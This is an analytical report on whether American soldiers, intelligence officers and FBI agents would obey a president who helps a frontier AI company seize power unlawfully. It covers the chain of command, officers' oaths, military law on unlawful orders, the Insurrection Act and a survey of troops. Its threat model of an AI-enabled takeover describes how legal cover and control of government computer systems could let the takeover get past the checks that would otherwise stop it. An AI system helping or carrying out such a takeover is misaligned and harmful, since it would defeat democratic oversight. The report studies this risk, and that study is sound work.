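# Would Security Agencies Obey an Elected Leader Who Backs an AI Company Seizing Power?

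## What situation is in question, and who takes orders from whom?

A state's security agencies are its armed forces, intelligence services and federal police. In a democracy they are under civilian control, which means that elected civilians, not officers, decide whether and for what purpose the state uses armed force. This report is about what members of those agencies would do if the elected head of government sided with a private company that was taking power unlawfully. The company would be a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable AI systems of its time. Most such companies are American, so the United States is the main case. Because no such event has happened, most of the evidence comes from law and from earlier crises that only partly resemble it.

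This report considers a case in which an AI company exercises powers that no law gives it, such as deciding who receives public money, directing police work or stopping a legislature from meeting. The head of government could stop the company but instead helps it or tells others to stand aside. A company that is merely large and influential doesn't qualify, since it can lobby hard and win enormous contracts without doing anything illegal. Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), so the company and its patron would mainly be breaking much older law, such as the Constitution's grant of lawmaking and spending powers to Congress.

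When a leader who lawfully holds office unlawfully seizes more power, political scientists call it a self-coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls it an executive coup. Both terms apply even if the company ends up with most of the power, because the president has to take that power before he can hand it over. He has no authority to suspend Congress or to give its spending power to a firm.

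### When the order comes from the lawful commander

Suppose first that a company acted against the state, say by shutting down government networks to extract concessions, and that the president opposed it. FBI agents would investigate, prosecutors would bring charges, and the president could call on the military if necessary. Legal duty, orders and career interest would all give officials reason to act against the company. The main uncertainty would be whether the agencies were strong enough to stop it.

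If the president sides with the company, the agencies' strength matters much less. They may have ample means to stop the company, but the president, who is entitled to direct them, tells them not to or tells them to assist it. An officer who complies may be helping to end constitutional government, while one who moves against the company anyway is disobeying the commander in chief and may have committed a serious crime if he has misread the law.

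Orders to stand aside are probably harder to resist than orders to assist. A soldier told to drag a senator out of the Capitol can see that he is helping a seizure of power, which is harder to see when the order is to stay in barracks, as he does on most days.

Civilian control offers little guidance here, because it determines only who commands the military, and a commander can still act outside the law. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), Rosa Brooks, a law professor who has held senior posts in the Defense Department, warned that civilian control of the military does not guarantee democracy. In a note, she cites the scholar Yehuda Ben Meir, who observed that many totalitarian governments have had very firm civilian control of their armies.

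### Three versions of the case

In an open breach, the president orders troops or agents to detain legislators or keep them out of their chamber while the company takes over legislative functions. Nobody cites a statute that plausibly authorizes this. The Capitol Police answer to Congress, so the order could lead to a confrontation between two federal forces.

In a breach with legal cover, the president declares an emergency, perhaps after a cyberattack on the power grid, and puts the company in charge of public systems such as benefit payments or police databases. Legal cover means a statute, declaration, legal opinion or contract that makes an order look lawful to those who receive it, whether or not a court would agree. Troops might receive orders to guard the company's data centers, and federal agents to escort its staff into a government building and remove officials who object. The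 president might also invoke the Insurrection Act, the statutes that let him use troops inside the country to suppress rebellion or enforce the law. A judge could find all of this illegal months later, but the troops and agents would have to decide whether to obey on the day they received their orders.

The third version is a gradual transfer by contract. The company first runs an agency's software, then sorts its cases, then in practice decides them, and officials lose the staff and records they would need to take the work back. Many of the individual steps may be lawful. Officials may never receive an alarming order, only requests to grant access or retire an old system.

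The nearest American precedent for this version is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a small team led by the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk that President Trump set up in January 2025. According to Brooks, the president gave Musk's hand-picked computer specialists access and authority, and they rapidly took control of payroll, personnel and data systems, first at agencies such as the Treasury and the government's central personnel office and eventually at nearly every federal agency. Senior career officials lost access to their buildings and computers overnight. Many of the agencies that had resisted what they saw as unlawful initiatives in Trump's first term complied quickly this time, and Brooks attributes the speed to their dependence on networked systems.

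DOGE is only an analogy, because it was a government body acting for the president rather than a company acquiring powers of its own. Lawsuits over its actions were also pending when Brooks wrote. But it is evidence that a leader can overcome much of an agency's resistance without soldiers, by controlling its computers.

A real attempt could move from one version to another. A leader could begin with contracts, declare an emergency if a court objected, and send agents to the legislature only if both steps failed.

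### The American chain of command

The chain of command is the line along which military orders pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command explains that in the United States, orders for operations go from the president to the secretary of defense (who has also used the title "Secretary of War" since September 2025) and then to the combatant commanders. These four-star officers direct operations in a region of the world or in a field such as cyberspace. Forces outside the combatant commands answer to the president through the secretary of defense and the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

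Northern Command handles homeland defense and military support to civil authorities, so an order to put active-duty troops around a company's data centers would normally go through its commander. But the president has some freedom over the route, because the statute, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the Defense Department, begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President". On a plain reading, a president could bypass a reluctant secretary of defense without dismissing him first.

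The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the officer most people would look to in such a crisis, is the president's principal military adviser and commands nobody. He can transmit orders, and by law he must present any dissenting views from the other chiefs, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that they have no executive authority over combatant forces. If the chairman thinks an order is illegal, he can tell the president so, but his objection does not cancel the order.

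Congress is also outside the chain of command. It declares war, and it funds the armed forces and makes rules for them, though the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The Senate confirms the senior commanders. These powers are large but work slowly, and none of them lets a member of Congress give orders to troops.

### The National Guard

State governors are the other elected officials who command troops. The National Guard is a part-time force that serves both the states and the federal government, and who commands it depends on its members' legal status. Knight (2026) described three such statuses in testimony to Vermont's legislature. On state active duty, the state pays and the governor commands. Under Title 32 of the US Code, the federal government pays but the governor still commands. Under Title 10, the Guard becomes a federal force and the president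 commands it.

A governor who opposed the company would therefore command Guard troops, but the president might federalize them. Presidents have rarely done this against a governor's wishes. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the deployment of about four thousand troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 as the first such case in sixty years. Courts can also limit this power. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reports that in December 2025 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Trump likely lacked authority under the statute he had relied on to federalize Guard troops for use around Chicago. Some states also have separate defense forces, which, as Knight pointed out, no president can federalize.

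Washington, DC, has no governor. Its Guard reports to the president, according to USAFacts' *What is the National Guard and what does it do?*. In an open breach against Congress, the president would already command the nearest Guard troops.

### Intelligence agencies and the FBI

The intelligence agencies have no single chain of command like the military's. The Congressional Research Service (2024) counts 18 organizations in the intelligence community, of which two are independent and 16 are spread over six departments.

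The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is one of nine intelligence organizations in the Defense Department, so it answers to the president through the secretary of defense. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is independent of any department. It collects intelligence mainly from human sources and carries out covert activities at the president's direction. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is part of the Justice Department, under the attorney general, and is both an intelligence service and a police force. Its agents can make arrests, which matters if the task is to detain a legislator or a company executive.

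The director of national intelligence is the president's principal intelligence adviser and coordinates all 18 intelligence agencies, but does not directly command their operations. In October 2026, Trump also put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies. KUNR lists an under secretary of defense among its members. The group reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, and is due to produce a report within 120 days.

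Asking an intelligence chief to coordinate AI policy is not sinister, since the technology has obvious security uses, and the group commands no troops or agents. But the official who would be expected to warn the president about a dangerous AI company also manages the government's relations with such companies. If the president had already sided with the company, a warning sent through this official would go no further than the president.

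### The oath

American military officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. In the U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers*, they swear to "support and defend the Constitution of the United States against all enemies ..." and to discharge the duties of their office faithfully. The statute that prescribes this oath also requires it of civil servants who hold federal office.

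Enlisted personnel also swear to defend the Constitution, but they add a promise to obey the president and their officers, according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces. Valenzuela (2015), in *The difference between Oath of Office, Oath of Enlistment*, gives the usual explanation for the difference, that officers have authority a politician could exploit, so their loyalty should go to the Constitution and not to any person. He concludes that officials cannot manipulate officers to gain control of the military.

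Military officers swear to defend the Constitution and do not promise to obey the president, but their oath does not settle who decides what the Constitution requires when the president and Congress disagree. A president backing an AI company could claim that he was defending the Constitution and that the protesters outside the company's offices were the domestic enemies. Officers are also still subject to military law, which punishes them for disobeying lawful orders just as it punishes privates. But an officer who helped to shut down Congress could not defend himself by saying that he had sworn to do whatever the president told him.

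### Parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system, the prime minister or chancellor is usually not the head of state and stays in office only while the legislature tolerates them. British Army recruits swear allegiance to the monarch, and ministers direct the forces in the monarch's name. In Germany, the defense minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes command only during a formal state of defense.

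In a parliamentary system, the lawful commander can change quickly. A British government that loses a vote of confidence must, by convention, resign or call an election, whereas removing an American president takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. A prime minister who backed the company against the wishes of parliament would have to stop it from voting, which would push him toward open defiance early on. If he had a loyal majority, however, the British Parliament could pass almost any law, including one that hands public functions to the company, and soldiers and officials could not then object that the handover was illegal. Reluctant officers might look to a monarch or ceremonial president instead, but such figures normally act on the advice of those same ministers.

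### From obedience to refusal

An official who receives a troubling order has at least six options, and they have quite different effects. People often discuss only two of them, obeying and refusing.

| Response | What the official does | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying | Carries it out as given | It goes ahead |
| Advising against | Objects to a superior, then carries out the final decision | It goes ahead unless the superior reconsiders |
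| Slow-rolling | Delays it or half-carries it out without openly refusing | It stalls or weakens, and the leader may not know why |
| Resigning | Leaves the post | It goes to a deputy or successor |
| Reporting | Tells an authority outside the chain, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee | It continues until someone acts on the report |
| Refusing | Openly declines and stays in the post | It stops there until a superior disciplines or replaces the official |

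Officials can combine these options. A general might advise against an order, lose the argument, and then report it to Congress or resign. Resigning is harder for soldiers than for civilians such as FBI agents, who can simply leave. Enlisted personnel serve fixed terms, and an officer's resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it.

Slow-rolling an order and refusing it can look alike from outside, since neither carries it out, but a refusal gives the leader and the courts something to respond to. Slow-rolling is safer for the official and much harder for others to judge, and officials can use it just as easily against a lawful policy they dislike.

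Which responses are useful depends on whether power is seized openly or transferred gradually. In an open breach, the unit sent to enforce the takeover could decide the outcome within hours by refusing. In a gradual transfer, there may be no order worth refusing, and a contracting officer is more likely than a general to notice the pattern. The most that official can do may be to report it and find someone outside the chain of command who is willing to act.

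## When must a soldier refuse an order, and do soldiers know it?

An American soldier can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order. He can also go to prison for committing a crime under orders, but when an order's legality is in doubt, disobeying is riskier. The duty to refuse is clear only when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary understanding would know it was illegal. An order to shoot prisoners meets that test, but most orders that a president might give on behalf of an AI company would not.

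### Disobedience as a crime

Two articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice cover most disobedience. Article 90 applies to a soldier who willfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The officer must have given the command to that soldier personally, and the soldier must have known of it. Article 92 covers violations of general orders and regulations, disobedience of lawful orders from other members of the armed forces, and dereliction of duty.

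The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who advise troops, lists the maximum penalties for disobeying orders. Under Article 90, a soldier faces up to five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge, or death in time of war. Under Article 92, the maximum is two years' confinement for violating a general order and six months for disobeying most other orders.

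Article 92 also makes it risky to stall on an order. A soldier who deliberately neglects his duties, or performs them with inexcusable inefficiency, is derelict and can get six months in confinement if he did it willfully. Military courts have accepted a reasonable delay where an order set no time for compliance, but normally the soldier must act at once. Saying in advance that he will refuse a future order is not yet disobedience, so a general could tell the president today that he would never detain a senator, though he might lose his command.

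Both articles apply only to lawful orders. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and soldiers disobey it at their own risk. This inference does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. An order must come from someone with authority to give it, serve a military purpose and require a specific act. A soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy does not excuse disobedience.

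The Manual's exception for orders that serve private interests is very narrow. Disobeying an order is not punishable under Article 90 if the order's sole object is "some private end", such as repainting a chief executive's house. The word "sole" excludes orders that also have a public purpose. In a 1955 case about enlisted men working in an officers' dining club, a military court held that an order is lawful if it benefits the command as well as individuals. A president who sided with an AI company could find a public purpose, such as protecting the power grid, for almost any order, and the company's profit would then be legally irrelevant.

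An order can also be illegal for reasons the soldier can't see. The Orders Project quotes a military appeals court, which explained that an order may look valid but be illegal because it derives from an unlawful command higher up. For example, a sergeant who tells his squad to block a road may be passing on the last step of an illegal plan that began in the White House.

### Obedience as a defense

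Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual, a soldier on trial for, say, unlawfully detaining someone has a defense if he acted under orders, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) confirmed that the prosecution must disprove this defense beyond a reasonable doubt.

A soldier who refused gets no such help. He has to show that the order was illegal, and a sincere belief that it was does not protect him if the judge disagrees.

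| The order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | A crime under Article 90 or 92 |
| Unlawful, but an ordinary person could miss it | Rule 916(d) protects him unless he knew | No crime, provided he persuades a judge that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | He is answerable for the crime he committed | No crime |

A soldier who is unsure about an order and cares only about his own legal risk should therefore obey it, because he will probably have a defense if the order turns out to be illegal, but he won't have one if he refuses an order that turns out to be legal.

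According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders but no general duty to disobey unlawful ones, though people often speak of one. Soldiers have reason to refuse a manifestly unlawful order mainly because they could be tried for any crime they commit in following it. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual expressly requires them to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to kill people who have surrendered, but it doesn't require them to check their orders for doubtful points of law. Shutting down Congress in peacetime would be a grave breach of the Constitution, but it probably wouldn't violate the law of war.

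Whether soldiers are tried for obeying an illegal order also depends on who holds power afterward. The president who gave the order commands the officers who convene courts-martial, and he can pardon federal crimes. If the seizure of power succeeds, the soldiers who helped have little to fear from prosecutors, so the threat of punishment for obeying deters only those who expect the attempt to fail.

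### What the courts have decided

The leading American case on obedience concerns First Lieutenant William Calley. On March 16, 1968, his platoon entered the South Vietnamese village of My Lai, met no hostile fire and found only unarmed villagers. The soldiers gathered them into groups, and Calley and at least one other soldier shot them at close range. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison, and a general reduced the sentence to twenty years, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975).

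Calley's main defense was that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone in the village, which the captain denied. The trial judge told the members of the court-martial that any such order would have been illegal, and that they had to decide whether Calley knew this or whether a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it in his place. Calley's lawyers wanted a more lenient test, under which a soldier would be guilty only if the illegality was obvious to a person of "the commonest understanding". The U.S. Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), holding that even the most ignorant man in the Army must have known that he could not kill these people.

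Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, thought the ordinary-understanding test was too strict for combat. He objected that it allows serious punishment of soldiers whose training inclines them to obey and of soldiers who lack ordinary understanding.

The majority conceded, however, that nobody can reasonably expect a soldier under the stress of combat to make "a refined legal judgment" on a question about which people may considerably disagree. That concession matters more for a seizure of power than the test itself, because people disagree about nearly every question concerning a president's emergency powers, whereas nobody disagreed about shooting captive children. The lawyer for a soldier who had helped a takeover would quote that passage to the court.

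Michael New, an Army medic, refused an order that came out of a president's foreign policy. In 1995 the Army assigned his battalion to a United Nations force in Macedonia and ordered its members to wear UN caps and badges with their uniforms. New reported in an unaltered uniform, declined a second chance to comply, and received a bad-conduct discharge. He argued that the badges violated Army uniform regulations, and that the deployment was illegal because President Clinton had misrepresented it to Congress and failed to comply with a statute on UN missions.

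The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces rejected both arguments in *United States v. Michael G. New* (2001). It held that a military judge decides whether an order was lawful, so a soldier can't put that question to the panel of service members that acts as the jury. The judges refused to consider whether the deployment was legal because they considered it a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president.

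This weakens the position of anyone who would refuse to help an AI company on constitutional grounds. A soldier who won't guard the company's offices because the president has usurped Congress's spending power is asking a court-martial to settle a dispute between Congress and the president. Judge Effron, who agreed with the result in New's case, warned that courts-martial must not become a means of settling such disputes. But he also said that when an order directs a soldier to commit a crime, or violates the soldier's own rights, a military judge may not avoid the issue by calling it political.

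Judges might also defer less to a president who used troops at home. The court in New's case cited an earlier ruling about Vietnam. That ruling had treated the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills as different because it arose from a purely domestic dispute. The court in New's case also quoted Justice Jackson's view that a president deserves the widest latitude in commanding force "at least when turned against the outside world". In December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against a domestic deployment in the Chicago case, but Illinois had brought that suit, not a soldier. A soldier who wants a ruling on his own order may have to disobey it and stand trial.

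New's case is also relevant to orders to stand aside. The court repeated its earlier statement that the duty to disobey covers only "a positive act that constitutes a crime", and only when the act's illegality is beyond rational doubt. Staying in barracks while the company takes over a government department is not a positive act, so on this reading soldiers would have no duty to disobey an order to do nothing, even if that let the takeover succeed.

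The officer fared worse in a much older case, *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Navy Captain Little captured a Danish ship on instructions from President Adams's administration that went beyond what Congress had allowed, and the owner sued him. According to The Orders Project, Chief Justice Marshall held Little personally liable for the damages because, at that time, even a reasonable order from a superior was no defense in such a suit if it proved unlawful.

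Captain Little had to pay damages and did not face prison, and Rule 916(d) now gives an obedient soldier much more protection in a criminal trial. But the case still establishes that a president's instructions cannot make lawful what Congress has forbidden. An official who gave the company control of federal spending and cited the president's signature would be making the argument that failed for Little.

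### Germany, Israel and the Rome Statute

Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act gives soldiers somewhat more freedom to refuse orders. It is not disobedience for a soldier to ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and he must not follow an order if doing so would be a crime. If he follows it anyway, he is guilty only if he recognized the crime or it was obvious from what he knew. A soldier who refuses an order because he wrongly believes it violates human dignity or serves no official purpose can also be excused, if he could not have avoided the mistake and nobody could reasonably have expected him to use legal remedies first. American courts have been much less forgiving of honest mistakes.

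Israel's test comes from the trial of border policemen who shot Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 for breaking a curfew the villagers did not know about. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it as a warning that it is forbidden. This describes orders that anyone can see are wrong, but an order to hand over a password is not obviously wrong.

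Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, also makes manifest unlawfulness the limit. Superior orders are a defense only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The treaty covers only the gravest international crimes, so it would not apply to a bloodless takeover of a government's computers in any country. The United States has not joined the treaty.

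### Four orders

In the scenario where the breach has legal cover, the president declares an emergency after a cyberattack and puts the company in charge of public systems. Suppose Congress is preparing to vote to stop him. Over two weeks, different soldiers receive orders to guard the company's data center, give its staff access to a military network, clear protesters from the legislature, and detain legislators.

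The soldiers at the data center have no duty to refuse the order to guard it, and refusing would probably be a crime. Guarding property is ordinary military work, the attack gives the military a reason to do it, and standing at a gate is not a crime. The soldiers could have a duty to refuse if they were ordered to turn away federal marshals carrying a court order, because that would obstruct a court.

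The administrator who must open the military network has, at best, an arguable duty to refuse. Contractors work on military networks every day, so he may see nothing odd in the order. He could argue that the order is illegal if the staff lack the required clearances or if it conflicts with a regulation from higher authority. But in New's case, Judge Effron listed as an open question when a soldier may rely on one of the military's many regulations to disobey a direct command. The president or the secretary of defense could also waive or rewrite most of these rules, which would leave the administrator with no argument. Yet the order he receives may matter more than all the others, given how quickly agencies gave way to DOGE once it controlled their computers.

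Whether soldiers must refuse to clear the protesters is also arguable and depends largely on the method. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorized it. The Insurrection Act authorizes it in several cases, including whenever the president "considers" that unlawful obstruction has made normal law enforcement impracticable, so a private would have little basis for disputing his judgment. An order to push the crowd back with shields would probably be presumed lawful, but an order to fire on unarmed people who threaten nobody would be manifestly unlawful.

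Between those extremes, a commander can sometimes reinterpret an order. The Orders Project suggests asking whether a doubtful order can be read in a lawful way. In its example, a leader who is ordered to shoot protesters in the legs instead tells subordinates to be firm but stay within the law. This could save lives, but if the building was being cleared to stop the vote, clearing it with less force would still stop the vote.

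Only the order to detain legislators creates a clear duty to refuse, and only if its sole basis is the president's wish to prevent the vote. The Constitution protects members of Congress from arrest while they attend its sessions, except for treason, felony or breach of the peace, and seizing anyone without a legal basis is a crime. A president could invoke the exception by accusing the legislators of treason.

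Ghiotto (2025) argues that troops lack the tools to judge even orders more extreme than arresting legislators. He discusses Justice Sotomayor's hypothetical, in which a president orders SEAL Team 6, a Navy commando unit, to kill a political rival. The president could claim that the Constitution or a power delegated by Congress authorized the killing, which would give the order what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of lawfulness". An arrest would be easier to make look lawful than an assassination. A soldier who recognized the legislators and knew about the vote should still refuse, but one who had a list of names, a warrant and a briefing about a terrorist plot might not realize the order was unlawful.

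In this example, soldiers have a clear duty to refuse only when the takeover is almost complete. Before then, the company gets protection and access through orders that soldiers may well have to obey. The guard at the data center can't justify refusing by saying that other soldiers will be ordered to arrest senators next week, because a court would judge his order by itself.

Soldiers who try to solve this problem by refusing together also risk being charged with mutiny. Under Article 94, soldiers commit mutiny if they refuse orders in concert, with intent to override lawful military authority, and the maximum penalty is death. They would have a good defense if the orders were unlawful, but they could be sentenced to death if a judge ruled that the orders were lawful.

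Under the same article, service members commit sedition if they join in a revolt or disturbance intended to overthrow lawful civil authority. They also commit an offense if they fail to do their utmost to stop a sedition in their presence. Soldiers who watched their comrades drag legislators out of the chamber could therefore be guilty through inaction, despite what the court in New's case wrote about positive acts. But prosecutors would have to prove that the comrades meant to overthrow the government and did not simply believe they were following lawful orders.

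### What soldiers say about unlawful orders

Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops between June 13 and 30, 2025, during the military deployment to Los Angeles. They reported in The Conversation (2025) that 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment.

UMass Amherst (2025) reported the result as showing that 80% of troops understand their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. The university doesn't show how it calculated that figure, but it equals 100% minus the 9%, 9% and 2%. If it was calculated that way, the 80% are the people who gave some other answer, which is weak evidence that they understand a legal duty.

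In their open answers, about a quarter of the troops surveyed described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and another 8% described immoral ones. Just over 40% named specific orders that they would feel bound to disobey. Harming civilians was the most common example, at 26%, while 15% gave others, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops. If no answer was counted twice, these groups add up to about 74%, and the researchers do not describe the rest of the 80%.

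They also did not explain in their article how they recruited the 818, so it would be unwise to treat the percentages as estimates for the whole force. Troops who agree to answer questions about unlawful orders may have thought more about such orders than other troops have.

A larger problem is the gap between knowing the duty and being willing to act on it. Only a third to half of the respondents were willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Most of these are easy cases legally, and refusing on a questionnaire has no consequences. Carpenter called it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

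Small changes in the survey also changed the answers. Of the troops who were asked first about a nuclear attack on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had already answered questions about the duty to disobey. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. The 69% is a poor measure of obedience in general, because some respondents may have assumed that a nuclear order would come in a war that justified it. But thinking about the law for a few minutes evidently made a difference, which suggests that training could too.

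The survey's main weakness as evidence about a seizure of power is that nearly all the specific orders in it are atrocities. A seizure of power might involve very different orders, such as guarding a building or opening a network. More respondents judged illegality by international law than by American law, and international law contains little about who may run American benefit payments. A few did mention the Constitution or the use of troops for deportations, while others expected American law to change to permit orders that are now illegal. The survey provides fair evidence that many troops would recognize a massacre as unlawful, but very little that they would recognize an unlawful transfer of power.

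Some respondents said they would confront their superiors. Others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that one soldier's disobedience, even if indirect, makes it easier for others to disobey. She also found that refusal is most effective when it is open.

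My Lai shows that even when an order is plainly illegal, whether it is obeyed can depend on the individual soldier. Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand his machine gun to Calley. Private Paul Meadlo obeyed, and the killing continued despite the two refusals.

### Asking a lawyer first

A group of Democratic lawmakers told troops in a November 2025 video to refuse illegal orders. Boccia (2025), in *Can military members refuse orders?*, then asked former military lawyers about the choice troops face. John Dehn, a former Army lawyer, said that "disobedience isn't the first step" and that the military advises soldiers to seek clarification and, if possible, legal advice. Soldiers would usually ask a judge advocate, a uniformed military lawyer who advises commanders on whether orders are lawful. They can also make a formal complaint,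 go to an inspector general or write to members of Congress. Judge Effron noted in New's case that federal law protects soldiers from reprisal for contacting Congress or an inspector general.

This is sensible advice for most doubtful orders, and probably the best a junior soldier can do. But following it takes time, and the soldiers outside the legislature may have only minutes. The former lawyers told Boccia that by the time an order reaches the ranks, a military lawyer has probably already judged it lawful. A soldier who asks about an order to help the AI company may therefore be told that it is legal. That answer strengthens his defense if he obeys and makes it much harder to refuse.

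## How can a president give a power grab legal cover?

A president who backed an AI company's takeover would sign a proclamation about unrest, an emergency declaration about the power grid and perhaps a few contracts, rather than announce that he was abolishing Congress's powers. Each document would cite a statute that earlier presidents had used, so a military lawyer who told a soldier that an order was lawful would usually have a document to point to. No statute lets a president give the government to a company, but soldiers would only receive orders to guard a building or clear a street, and the presumption of lawfulness would apply to each order separately.

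A judge may eventually want evidence that the emergency was real, but a battalion commander mostly needs to know that the president signed something and that government lawyers approved it.

### The Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act gives a president the broadest legal cover for using troops at home. The Constitution lets Congress decide when a president may do so, as Democracy Journal's *The Most Dangerous Law in America* explains, and Congress has delegated that power to the president through a series of laws since 1792. Three sections of the Act permit a deployment.

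| Section | What must be happening | Who must ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | The state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature can't meet |
| 252 | Unlawful obstruction or rebellion that, in the president's view, makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | Nobody |
| 253 | Insurrection, domestic violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights their state fails to protect, or that obstructs federal law | Nobody |

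Suppose crowds block the entrance to a data center where the company processes federal benefit payments. The president could invoke section 252 by saying that the crowds were an unlawful obstruction and that marshals with court orders couldn't clear them. Section 253 might be even easier to invoke, because it covers any "conspiracy" that obstructs federal law. Read literally, that could include two people who agree to block a marshal's car. Just Security's *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (2026) rejects that reading, but a president looking for legal cover would use it anyway.

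Section 253, the U.S. Code's *Interference with State and Federal law*, also lets the president act by using the militia or the armed forces, "or by any other means". His lawyers could argue that the company's surveillance software was one of those means. That would stretch a phrase Congress wrote long before software existed, but it would give an official a statute to cite.

Before using troops under any of these sections, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home. This requirement is easy to meet, and it gives commanders a formal public document to show their troops.

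The Insurrection Act does not define key terms such as "rebellion" and "obstruction" (Croner 2026, *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*). Croner, a former NSA lawyer, thinks courts should define them themselves. In the Chicago case, the federal appeals court did so with a similar statute and held that "political opposition is not rebellion".

### Martin v. Mott

Whether the president has the final say on the existence of an emergency depends largely on an 1827 Supreme Court case. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored a presidential call to muster during the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and when a deputy marshal seized his mare to cover the fine, Mott sued to get her back. He argued, in part, that the conditions for calling out the militia had not existed. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Story wrote that the authority to decide whether the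 emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President" and that the president's decision was "conclusive upon all other persons".

The Trump administration cited *Martin v. Mott* in 2025 to argue that courts couldn't review its National Guard deployments at all. Braver and Dehn (2025), in *Deference Due?*, call this a misuse of the case. According to Croner, Justice Story was writing about a foreign invasion and worried that discipline would suffer if every militiaman could judge the president's reasons. The Chicago appeals court likewise distinguished review by courts from review by "subordinate militiamen". But when the Chicago case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Alito dissented, treating *Mott* as the closest precedent and objecting that the trial judge had given it no weight.

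The narrow reading of *Mott* helps soldiers little more than the broad one. Even the scholars who want judges to examine a president's claims accept that, under *Mott*, subordinates may not. A lieutenant who believed the president had invented an insurrection to protect a company would be in the same position as Mott, who lost his case.

Judges disagree about how much to defer to a president who invokes the Insurrection Act. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, disagrees with the "highly deferential" standard adopted by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His argument, which Reason's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026) summarizes, rests on the word "considers" in section 252. Congress added that word to the condition for invoking the section in 1861, when people disputed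 whether Lincoln could use force against the seceding states. The conditions for invoking sections 251 and 253 don't contain it, and section 253 uses "considers" only for the choice of measures. Braver therefore concludes that courts owe the president no substantial deference about whether the conditions in those two sections exist.

Braver also thinks that a president can use section 252 only to enforce an actual court process, such as a warrant or an injunction, unless the courts have collapsed. He says a president can't create such a collapse by rhetoric alone. That should be reassuring in most cases, but a cyberattack that shut down the courts' computers would make a claim of collapse much more plausible, especially if the company was the only party able to say how long repairs would take.

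Judges have ruled against a president under a deferential standard. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the 2025 National Guard deployment to Los Angeles was illegal. Fox 11's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the judges found the claim of a "rebellion" there outside a "range of honest judgment". But the same three judges had allowed the deployment to go ahead in June 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), and the troops had left months before the final ruling. A takeover might need only a few weeks, so a ruling that slow could come too late to stop it.

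Judicial deference also depends on facts that the government supplies. The Los Angeles Times reports that another Ninth Circuit panel sided with Trump over troops in Portland partly because of data that the Justice Department later admitted were false. If the company ran the government's data systems, it could supply those facts.

### Posse Comitatus and Trump v. Illinois

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is the main law against using soldiers as police. It covers the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and a violation carries up to two years in prison. A president can lift the ban by invoking the Insurrection Act. The ban doesn't apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command, so a governor who supported the company could post them at its gates.

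Some people doubt that the Posse Comitatus Act was ever meant to restrain presidents. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act* argues that Congress wanted to stop marshals from calling on the Army on their own authority. It also traces the law to southern anger at federal troops who protected freed slaves. The group campaigns for stricter immigration enforcement, so it has a stake in the question, but the history of racial hostility is real.

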